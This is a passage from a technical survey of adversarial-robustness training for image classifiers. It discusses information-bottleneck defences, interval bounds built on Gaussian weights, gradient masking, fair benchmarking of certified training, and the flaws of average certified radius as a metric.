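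Xu and Zhang say that worst-case guarantees for robust generalisation are still often loose and cannot explain measured overfitting curves. They use their own bound as a diagnostic, estimating some of its terms from the 20 directions of greatest curvature. On CIFAR-10, the largest curvatures rose about fourfold in the 50 epochs after the first learning-rate cut, while robust test error increased. Training remains stable only up to a curvature of $2(1+\kappa)/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\kappa$ is the momentum. With $\kappa = 0.9$, cutting $\eta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises this limit from 38 to 380. Xu and Zhang also argue that a low worst-case loss requires high curvature in a few directions, so a penalty that flattens every direction can stop the network from fitting its training data.

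### The information bottleneck

A Gaussian prior on representations leads to a different kind of penalty. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, make one hidden layer random. For each image $x$, the network computes means $\mu_i(x)$ and standard deviations $s_i(x)$, and draws a representation $Z$ from the corresponding Gaussian. Training should keep the information that $Z$ carries about the class $Y$ and discard the rest of what it carries about the image $X$:

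$$\max\ I(Z,Y)-\gamma\,I(Z,X).$$

The mutual information $I$ measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Nobody can compute either term exactly for a deep network, so the method bounds both.

For the first term, let $q(y|z)$ be the class probabilities that the remaining layers compute from $z$. They cannot predict the class better on average than the true conditional probabilities, so $I(Z,Y)$ is at least the entropy of the labels minus the average cross-entropy. For the second term, let $p(z)$ be the distribution of representations over all images and $r(z)$ any prior. Then

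$$\mathbb E_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z|x)\,\|\,r(z)\big)=I(Z,X)+\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z)\,\|\,r(z)\big).$$

The last term cannot be negative, so the left-hand side is an upper bound for every choice of $r$. A standard normal prior gives it a closed form, and the training loss becomes

$$\mathbb E\big[-\log q(y|z)\big]+\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb E_x\sum_i\big(\mu_i^2+s_i^2-1-\log s_i^2\big).$$

A coordinate with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 adds 2.32 to the KL term, while one with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 adds nothing and carries no information about the image.

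A single Gaussian fits badly when the classes form separate clusters. The conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB) therefore uses one Gaussian per class, $\mathcal N(\mu_y,I)$, with a learned centre. It also fixes the variance of each representation at 1, so its penalty is proportional to $\tfrac12\|\mu(x)-\mu_y\|^2$. Suppose the representation $Z$ has one coordinate and there are two equally common classes, with a mean of 3 for every image in one class and −3 for every image in the other. With unit variances, the standard normal prior gives a penalty of 4.5, although $Z$ carries only about 0.69 nats of information, enough to identify the class. CEB's penalty is zero, which equals the information $Z$ carries about the image beyond its class.

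CEB is thus the tighter bound, but both methods bound mutual information, which is only indirectly related to robustness. Mutual information is averaged over natural images, which don't include attacked ones, so the network can give an attacked image a completely different representation without increasing the penalty. The normal prior is needed only to compute the penalty in closed form, and replacing it with the true distribution of representations would not fix this problem.

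### The bottleneck under stronger attacks

Early tests were encouraging. On MNIST, Alemi and colleagues found bottleneck networks much more accurate than ordinary ones under FGSM and the Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 attack. On ImageNet, they altered 30 images to be classified as "soccer ball". The attack succeeded on all 30 against an ordinary network but on only 17 against the bottleneck network, where it also needed much larger changes, but the bottleneck network still misclassified all 30 attacked images. Later work reported that CEB networks could outperform adversarially trained ones under PGD without losing clean accuracy.

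Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021) repeated such tests with stronger attacks in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*. On MNIST, bottleneck networks again did well under FGSM, but their accuracy stayed above 10% even at ε = 0.5. An attacker with that budget can turn every image into the same grey square, so that no classifier can do better than random guessing. FGSM had therefore missed much stronger attacks, a sign of gradient masking. Under forty-step PGD at ε = 0.2, adding random restarts reduced accuracy to zero.

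Some ordinary undefended networks were more accurate on CIFAR-10 under twenty-step PGD than Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, which scored 45.8%. Their accuracy fell to 0% under attacks from AutoAttack combined with another multi-target attack. Results for CEB networks varied widely between random seeds. Korshunova and colleagues examined the loss surface of the highest-scoring CEB network, which kept 15.8% accuracy. Its loss was almost flat around the image they plotted, so gradient-based attacks had little gradient to follow.

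Korshunova and colleagues conclude that earlier work had overestimated the robustness of bottleneck networks. It remains unclear whether the bottleneck gives any real robustness. Some CEB networks did significantly better than undefended ones under the strongest attack, but the experimenters could not explain the variation between seeds, and imperfect attacks may explain part of it.

They also built a toy problem in which the bottleneck ought to help. The sign of one feature, which ranges from −10 to 10, always gives the class. A second feature, between −1 and 1, has a sign that matches the class 90% of the time. One bit from the first feature is enough to classify every input, but the trained bottleneck classifier also relied on the second, so an attack that shifted the second feature alone by 1 lowered its accuracy. Minimising the training loss did not reliably produce the compact representation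 that the theory requires.

### Intervals that rely on Gaussian weights

In the methods above, a wrong Gaussian prior makes a bound looser. Alsubaihi, Bibi and colleagues (2019), in *Expected Tight Bounds for Robust Deep Neural Network Training*, use Gaussian weights in the proof itself. Their method takes two linear layers with a ReLU layer between them and first computes each hidden neuron's upper limit as IBP does. It then replaces the ReLU with zero if this limit is negative and with the identity otherwise. The block becomes linear, and for weights $W_1$ and $w_2$ and no biases its output interval is

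$$w_2^\top MW_1x\ \pm\ \epsilon\,\big|w_2^\top MW_1\big|\mathbf 1,$$

where $M$ is a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones that records the replacements. For deeper networks, the method repeats this step block by block.

For the earlier network that adds the ReLUs of $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$, the formula treats the output as $2x_1$ and gives the interval from −2 to 2. This contains the true range of 0 to 2, and its upper limit is exact, whereas IBP's is 4. But a network that adds the ReLUs of $x$ and $-x$, with $x$ between −1 and 1, outputs $|x|$, which ranges from 0 to 1. The formula computes $x-x=0$ and gives a zero-width interval, which misses almost the whole range. IBP gives a valid interval from 0 to 2.

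The theorem shows that, for independent Gaussian weights with mean zero and enough input dimensions, the interval contains the true range *in expectation*. Averaged over random networks, the lower limit is at most the true minimum and the upper limit is at least the true maximum. Even if the assumption holds, the interval may miss part of the true range for a particular network.

The proof also assumes that the true extremes stay within a fixed number of standard deviations of the average output as the input dimension $n$ grows. This is doubtful, because for a random linear function the worst-case change grows as $n$ while a typical random change grows as $\sqrt n$. The required number of standard deviations therefore grows as $\sqrt n$, which undermines the proof's comparison.

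In experiments, the intervals were often valid. On random networks with up to 1,000 hidden neurons, 15 input dimensions were enough for them to contain the sampled range. On random ten-layer networks, they could be more than a million times narrower than IBP's. Alsubaihi and colleagues also compared them with exact ranges on 100 images for a small network trained on MNIST. At ε = 0.01 and 0.02, the intervals always contained the true range and were 15 to 17 times narrower than IBP's. At ε = 0.03, they missed part of the true range for some images, covering 97% of it on average and 63.5% in the worst case.

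Alsubaihi and colleagues argue that weight decay and Gaussian starting values keep the Gaussian assumption approximately true for trained weights. They also warn that the intervals can be much looser than IBP's when the assumption fails. Weights with a bell-shaped histogram can still depend on one another, as they do in the $|x|$ network, and training creates such dependencies. Training on the intervals is also risky because gradient descent can lower the loss by making an interval too narrow.

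Networks trained on these intervals for MNIST and CIFAR-10 resisted PGD better than ordinary networks at similar clean accuracy. IBP training gave high robustness but much lower clean accuracy, and on MNIST it could train the largest network only at ε = 0.1, whereas training on these intervals worked at every radius. The experiments measured robustness only with PGD, which can miss gradient masking, and left out networks with low clean accuracy. Training on the intervals may therefore still improve robustness when the Gaussian assumption fails, but the guarantee no longer holds. A designer who uses them should certify the finished network with a verifier that doesn't depend on assumptions about its weights.

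## Testing whether a bound is well designed

A valid proof does not make a bound a good training loss. At small ε, pure IBP training penalises networks more than necessary, while mixtures that are not valid bounds train better ones. A designer therefore has to judge a bound by measurements on trained networks, and each of these measurements can reveal a different fault:

| Question | Measurement | Sign of failure |
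|---|---|---|
| What exactly does the formula bound? | Compare the bound on each image with the loss under a much stronger attack | The attack loss is higher |
| Does the bound rank networks as the target does? | Rank networks trained with several losses by the bound and by robust or certified accuracy | The two orders differ |
| Can gradient descent minimise it? | Compute the bound on networks trained with other losses | One of them has a lower value than the network trained on the bound |
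| Can its strength be tuned? | Vary the weight of the penalty and plot clean against robust accuracy | A simpler penalty gives the same curve |
| Do its assumptions hold after training? | Measure the assumed property on the finished network | The property weakens during training or as ε grows |
| What does it cost? | Give the baseline the same computing time | The baseline catches up |

### Validity, ranking and gradients

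An IBP bound should cover every allowed change, so a single image whose attack loss exceeds the bound reveals a programming error. A stronger attack may exceed the bound of You and Lee even when the code is correct, and the share of images on which this happens indicates how far a designer can trust a low training loss. Finding no such image is only weak evidence that the bound holds, because the stronger attack may also have missed the worst input. On a small network, a complete verifier can check whether the loss on any allowed input exceeds the bound.

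Spearman's rank correlation measures whether two quantities put networks in the same order. It is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Kaulen and colleagues used it to compare the certified accuracy from a cheap verifier, CROWN, with that from complete verification:

| Training method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
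| CROWN-IBP | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| SABR | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.33 | 0.98 | 1.00 (two networks) |

At 8/255, the fast verifier predicts the slow verifier's results well. At the smaller radii it can predict them poorly, especially for SABR and MTL-IBP, whose networks gain most from branch and bound. Each correlation is based on at most 13 networks, all of which had already done well under the fast verifier. Correlations tend to be lower in such a narrow group, so the fast verifier may be better at separating good networks from bad ones than the table suggests.

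The networks in such a ranking should come from several training losses, because a bound may correctly order networks trained with one loss but not those trained with another.

If a network trained with another loss has a lower value of the bound than one trained on the bound itself, better weights exist and gradient descent missed them. The designer can then look for the jumps and sensitivity that make tight relaxations hard to train. One check is to take a weight update of the usual size and compare the actual change in the bound with the change the gradient predicts. Large disagreements throughout training mean following the gradient is an unreliable way to lower the bound.

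The larger gradients of You and Lee's loss may act partly like a higher learning rate, which could confound the comparison with a baseline. A fair baseline would have its own learning rate tuned, or train on the attack loss multiplied by a constant.

### Strength, assumptions and cost

The cleanest ablation changes only the weight of the penalty and keeps the network, attack and training schedule fixed. Each weight gives one point on a curve of clean accuracy against robust accuracy. The earlier proposal to compare the quadratic bound with an adjustable penalty on changes in the logits is an example.

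Kaulen and colleagues ran a sweep of this kind for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10, with 20 values of the over-approximation coefficient between 10⁻⁶ and 1. They kept all other settings at the values that De Palma, Bunel and colleagues found. A full search over all settings gave roughly the same results, but could do better at a perturbation radius of 2/255 because the best values of the other settings depend on the coefficient. Such a sweep isolates a penalty's effect well, but it can understate what the method can achieve.

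Assumptions need checking on trained networks because training changes the properties they describe. For example, the link between adversarial training and the operator norm holds only if every ReLU stays either active or inactive across all allowed perturbations. Mao and colleagues estimated how many neurons violate this condition by passing 50 random perturbations of each MNIST image through the network. At ε = 0.1, a network trained with IBP had about a third as many switching neurons as one trained with EDAC, a strong attack-based method. Random sampling can miss some switches, but for certified networks the estimates were very close to the upper bounds from IBP.

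Comparing methods at equal training time can change the conclusion about whether a bound is worth using. In You and Lee's tests, adding the bound to Free-AT raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from 41.38% to 42.82% and its training time from 0.30 to 0.56 hours. N-FGSM without the bound took 0.58 hours and reached 45.17%, with 8 points more clean accuracy. With about half an hour of computing time, it is therefore better to change the attack than to add the bound to the loss.

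A measure of a method's training compute should include everything that the method needs. The distillation loss in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* adds only one forward pass through the teacher to each step of IBP and PGD training, but the designer must first train the teacher.

### Attacks adapted to the defence

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of gradient masking:

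- A one-step attack succeeds more often than a many-step attack. The many-step attack has probably become stuck.
- A black-box attack, which has no access to the network's gradients, succeeds more often than a white-box attack, which does.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change fails on some images. Such an attacker can replace the whole picture, so accuracy should fall to zero.
- Random sampling, with 100,000 or more tries per image, finds errors where the gradient-based attack finds none.
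- A much larger ε does not make the attack much more successful.

Plotting robust accuracy against ε, up to the largest possible change, checks the third and fifth signs together. The information-bottleneck networks described earlier failed this check.

*Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness testing, screens models before the full evaluation and sets a threshold of 0.15 for the discrepancy between white-box and black-box attacks. This threshold is convenient for sorting many models, but even a smaller advantage for the black-box attack deserves investigation.

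Athalye and colleagues warn that these signs may not identify every case, so a designer should also attack any weakness specific to the defence. If a defence cleans each image with a program that has no useful gradient, the attacker can run the program as usual but ignore it when computing the gradient, because the cleaned image resembles the original. If the defence is random, the attacker can average gradients over many random draws. Under such adapted attacks, the six defences that they broke completely kept between 0% and 9% accuracy. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, which did not mask gradients, kept 47%.

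A new training loss usually adds no cleaning step or randomness, so the attack should target whatever the loss suppresses. If the loss shrinks the logits, the attacker can use an objective that does not depend on their scale, and take larger steps with more restarts. If the loss keeps the logits stable at one training perturbation, the attacker can start from many other points in the allowed set.

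A gain under PGD alone is weak evidence of robustness. In You and Lee's experiments with FGSM-UAP, their bound raised accuracy by 0.94 points under 50-step PGD with ten restarts, but by only 0.01 under AutoAttack. With FGSM-GA, the gains were 3.08 points under PGD and 1.58 under AutoAttack. With PGD training, the two gains were almost equal, at 1.57 and 1.58 points, so that improvement is more credible.

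### Equal tuning and repeated runs

If a researcher tunes a new loss carefully but copies the baseline's results from an older paper, the comparison partly measures the difference in tuning. Mao and colleagues built the CTBENCH benchmark to remove this difference. They retrained six certified training methods with the same network, verifier and tuning procedure.

Mao and colleagues also found errors in earlier code. Batch normalisation rescales each neuron's values using their average and spread over the current batch of images. Some code changed these statistics partway through a training step, so different parts of the loss were computed on slightly different networks. Many published settings also led to overfitting, which they reduced by increasing a penalty on the weights until training and validation accuracy roughly matched.

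Almost all the methods improved, and the apparent advantage of recent ones shrank. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, IBP's certified error fell from 6.90% to 6.20%, while the lowest error among recent methods fell from 6.38% to 6.05%, which narrowed the relative gap from 8% to 2.5%. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, MTL-IBP's lead over IBP in certified accuracy shrank from 10.4 to 8.4 points, so most of that advantage was real.

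Even with equal tuning, a small difference may be due to chance. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports 46.95 ± 0.54% under AutoAttack for PGD training on CIFAR-10. If 0.54 is the standard deviation between runs, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.76, so a gap of less than about 1.5 points could easily be due to chance. Averaging five runs of each method reduces the standard deviation of the difference to 0.34.

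The choice of test images adds another error, which comparing networks image by image can reduce because different networks tend to fail on the same images. At ε = 0.3 on MNIST, Mao and colleagues found 452 of 10,000 images on which no method's network could be certified. There would have been almost none if the failures were independent. If two networks differ on only 400 of 10,000 images, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 0.2 percentage points. It would be about 0.7 points if the networks were tested on two independent sets of that size and had accuracies near 50%.

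Because of robust overfitting, all methods also need the same rule for choosing a checkpoint. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, robust test accuracy peaks immediately after the first cut in the learning rate, so comparing one method's best checkpoint with another's last would favour the first method. The rule should use validation images.

### Reading four models as a Pareto front

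One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. You and Lee's ResNet-18 results on CIFAR-10 give a small example of a Pareto front, with accuracies in per cent:

| Training method | Clean | Ten-step PGD | AutoAttack | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 81.53 | 52.99 | 48.33 | 2.34 |
| PGD training, constant quadratic bound | 80.24 | 54.58 | 49.91 | 2.64 |
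| PGD training, decreasing schedule | 82.78 | 53.33 | 49.02 | 2.64 |
| TRADES | 82.11 | 54.25 | 50.16 | 3.50 |

TRADES has higher clean and AutoAttack accuracy than PGD training, with or without the constant bound. Comparing only the two PGD models would miss this, and the bound would look like a reasonable trade because it gains 1.58 points under AutoAttack and loses 1.29 points of clean accuracy. The decreasing schedule also beats PGD training alone on both measures. The Pareto front therefore consists of the schedule, which has the highest clean accuracy, and TRADES, which has the highest AutoAttack accuracy.

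Which models are on the Pareto front depends on the measures used. If ten-step PGD replaces AutoAttack, the constant bound has the highest robust accuracy and is also on the front. If training time is added as a third measure, no model dominates any other, because TRADES takes a third longer than training with the bound.

Each row is a single run, so some of the differences may also be due to chance. TRADES leads the constant bound by only 0.25 points under AutoAttack, far too little to establish a difference, but its lead of 1.87 points in clean accuracy is more substantial. Each method also appears at only one strength. A different weight for the TRADES penalty would change that model's clean and robust accuracy, and could change which models it dominates.

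Adding clean and robust accuracy would produce a single winner, but the winner would depend on their weights. TRADES comes first with equal weights, and the schedule comes first if clean accuracy counts double. Bunzel (2026) keeps the two accuracies separate in *VanillaBench* for this reason, arguing that any single score hides information.

### Comparing certified training over the whole trade-off

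Kaulen and colleagues applied this approach to certified training by finding each method's whole front of clean and certified accuracy. They searched for settings with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next settings to try. Their search favoured settings likely to extend the front. It covered the learning rate, the length of each training phase, the training ε, the attack, the penalty on the weights and each method's own trade-off coefficient.

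For every method and benchmark, they ran 100 trials from each of three random seeds. They used IBP, CROWN-IBP and CROWN to certify the networks during the search, then tested some of the best networks with a complete verifier, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image. The table compares the clean and certified accuracy, in per cent, of some of the resulting networks with that of networks from CTBENCH.

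| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255: CTBENCH | Full search | CIFAR-10, 8/255: CTBENCH | Full search | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255: CTBENCH | Full search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49 / 55.99 | 69.18 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 50.98 / 35.35 | 26.77 / 19.82 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 / 57.11 | 76.33 / 60.94 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 52.47 / 34.41 | 28.44 / 22.14 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| SABR | 77.86 / 63.61 | 80.15 / 64.44 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 56.06 / 34.26 | 30.58 / 20.96 | 42.10 / 27.42 |
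| MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 54.18 / 35.27 | 35.97 / 27.73 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

Several earlier advances were smaller than claimed. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, MTL-IBP's lead over CROWN-IBP fell from 7.3 to 3.6 points in certified accuracy and from 11.2 to 3.5 points in clean accuracy. At 8/255, IBP matched MTL-IBP's certified accuracy, but its clean accuracy was about 3 points lower. The older methods improved partly because the search restored a gradual transition from the clean loss to the certified loss, which later work had dropped. On Tiny ImageNet, however, MTL-IBP's lead over IBP grew.

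On Tiny ImageNet and on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR does better at high clean accuracy and MTL-IBP at high certified accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 setting, another SABR network had 81.96% clean and 64.11% certified accuracy, and MTL-IBP's best certified accuracy is less than half a point higher. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, all four methods contribute to the combined front. IBP and CROWN-IBP do best at its high-clean end and SABR and MTL-IBP at its high-certified end, but the differences are modest.

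Kaulen and colleagues treat differences of less than 0.5 points from earlier results as insignificant, because 0.5 points was the largest standard deviation between training seeds. They trained each candidate only once during the search, so some networks reached the front by luck. They also tuned on the test images. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 search with separate validation images, the fronts were almost always worse, and always worse at 2/255. The accuracies in the table therefore overestimate accuracy on new images.

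The full procedure takes a lot of compute, but some of it is avoidable. Reducing the verifier's time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds left the CIFAR-10 fronts unchanged. At 2/255, the shorter limit cut total verification time from 1,311 to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 hours for SABR. Reducing the number of trials degraded the fronts more, although 50 trials per seed often approximated them well.

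### Why average certified radius misleads

Randomised smoothing gives each image its own certified radius, and many papers summarise a model by the average radius, counting misclassified images as zero. The small CIFAR-10 gain from the consistency penalty, mentioned earlier, was in this average. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) proved in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that a classifier that predicts the same class for every image can have an arbitrarily high average radius.

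Noise never changes a constant classifier's answer, so every image of the class it names gets the largest radius that the number of noisy samples allows. This limit grows indefinitely with more samples. Sun and colleagues compare this classifier with one that correctly identifies 90% of the noisy copies of every image, using two equally common classes and σ = 1. After the vote, the constant classifier is right on half the images and the other classifier is right on all of them.

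| Noisy copies per image | Constant classifier | Classifier that is right on 90% of copies |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking changes twice as the number of copies grows, although the classifiers stay the same. With the usual 100,000 copies, the constant classifier has an average radius of about 1.9, and the other's is less than 1.3. The average radius equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. The constant classifier's 50% accuracy extends to a radius of 3.8, which gives a larger area than the other's 100% accuracy up to about 1.3.

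Easy images dominate the average even for ordinary classifiers. Raising the share of correct noisy copies from 99% to 99.9% on one image adds about as much to the total as raising it from zero to 76% on another. Raising it from 10% to 45% adds nothing, because the vote is still wrong.

To test whether this bias affects research, Sun and colleagues designed a training method that exploits it. They started from Gaussian augmentation, discarded hard images during training, showed the network the easiest ones more often and searched for noise that would still fool it on those easy images. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the average radius rose from 0.562 to 0.760, just above the best earlier method's 0.757. Certified accuracy at radius 1 rose from 23.7% to 38.9%, but accuracy without an attack fell from 68.7% to 59.3%. The method therefore helps against large changes but does harm if small ones matter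 more, a trade-off that can't be seen from the average radius.

The measure has been influential. Sun and colleagues reviewed papers on smoothing from four leading conferences between 2020 and 2024. Of the ten that customised their model and claimed the best results, seven based the claim on average radius alone.

Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius, with σ chosen separately for each. If the number of samples may vary in use, they suggest showing how the share of noisy copies classified correctly is distributed over the test images. One model is then consistently better than another if, for every threshold between 50% and 100%, it has more images whose share exceeds the threshold.

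### The scale for judging a gain

A gain of one or two points means more when a reader knows how well the best models do. Bunzel lists the leading models on RobustBench, whose newest entry dates from 2024:

| Benchmark | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.6 | 75.28 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.13 | 44.78 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.80 | 62.12 |
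| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.51 | 87.28 |

The four ResNet-18 models above are about 25 points behind the CIFAR-10 leader under AutoAttack, so the constant bound's gain of 1.58 points closes about 6% of that gap. The leader is a much larger network, and its score does not depend on the training loss alone. All four leading models use *MeanSparse* (2024), which modifies a network's features after training. On the large CIFAR-10 network, it raised accuracy under 50-step PGD from 76.36% to 78.21% with almost no change in clean accuracy.

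The realistic ceiling on CIFAR-10 is also below 100%. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues predict in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) that robust accuracy will level off near 90% as models and datasets grow. They estimate a similar limit for people, because some attacked images no longer show their original class. With a ceiling near 90%, the leading model would have about 15 points left to gain.

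Clean accuracy should also be compared with that of an ordinarily trained model. Bunzel compared robust and ordinarily trained models of the same architecture and found that the robust ones were less accurate by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. You and Lee's ResNet-18 had 94.64% clean accuracy after ordinary training, which fell by 12.5 points with TRADES and 14.4 with the constant bound. Reporting only the 1.29-point difference between the bound and PGD training would leave out most of that loss.
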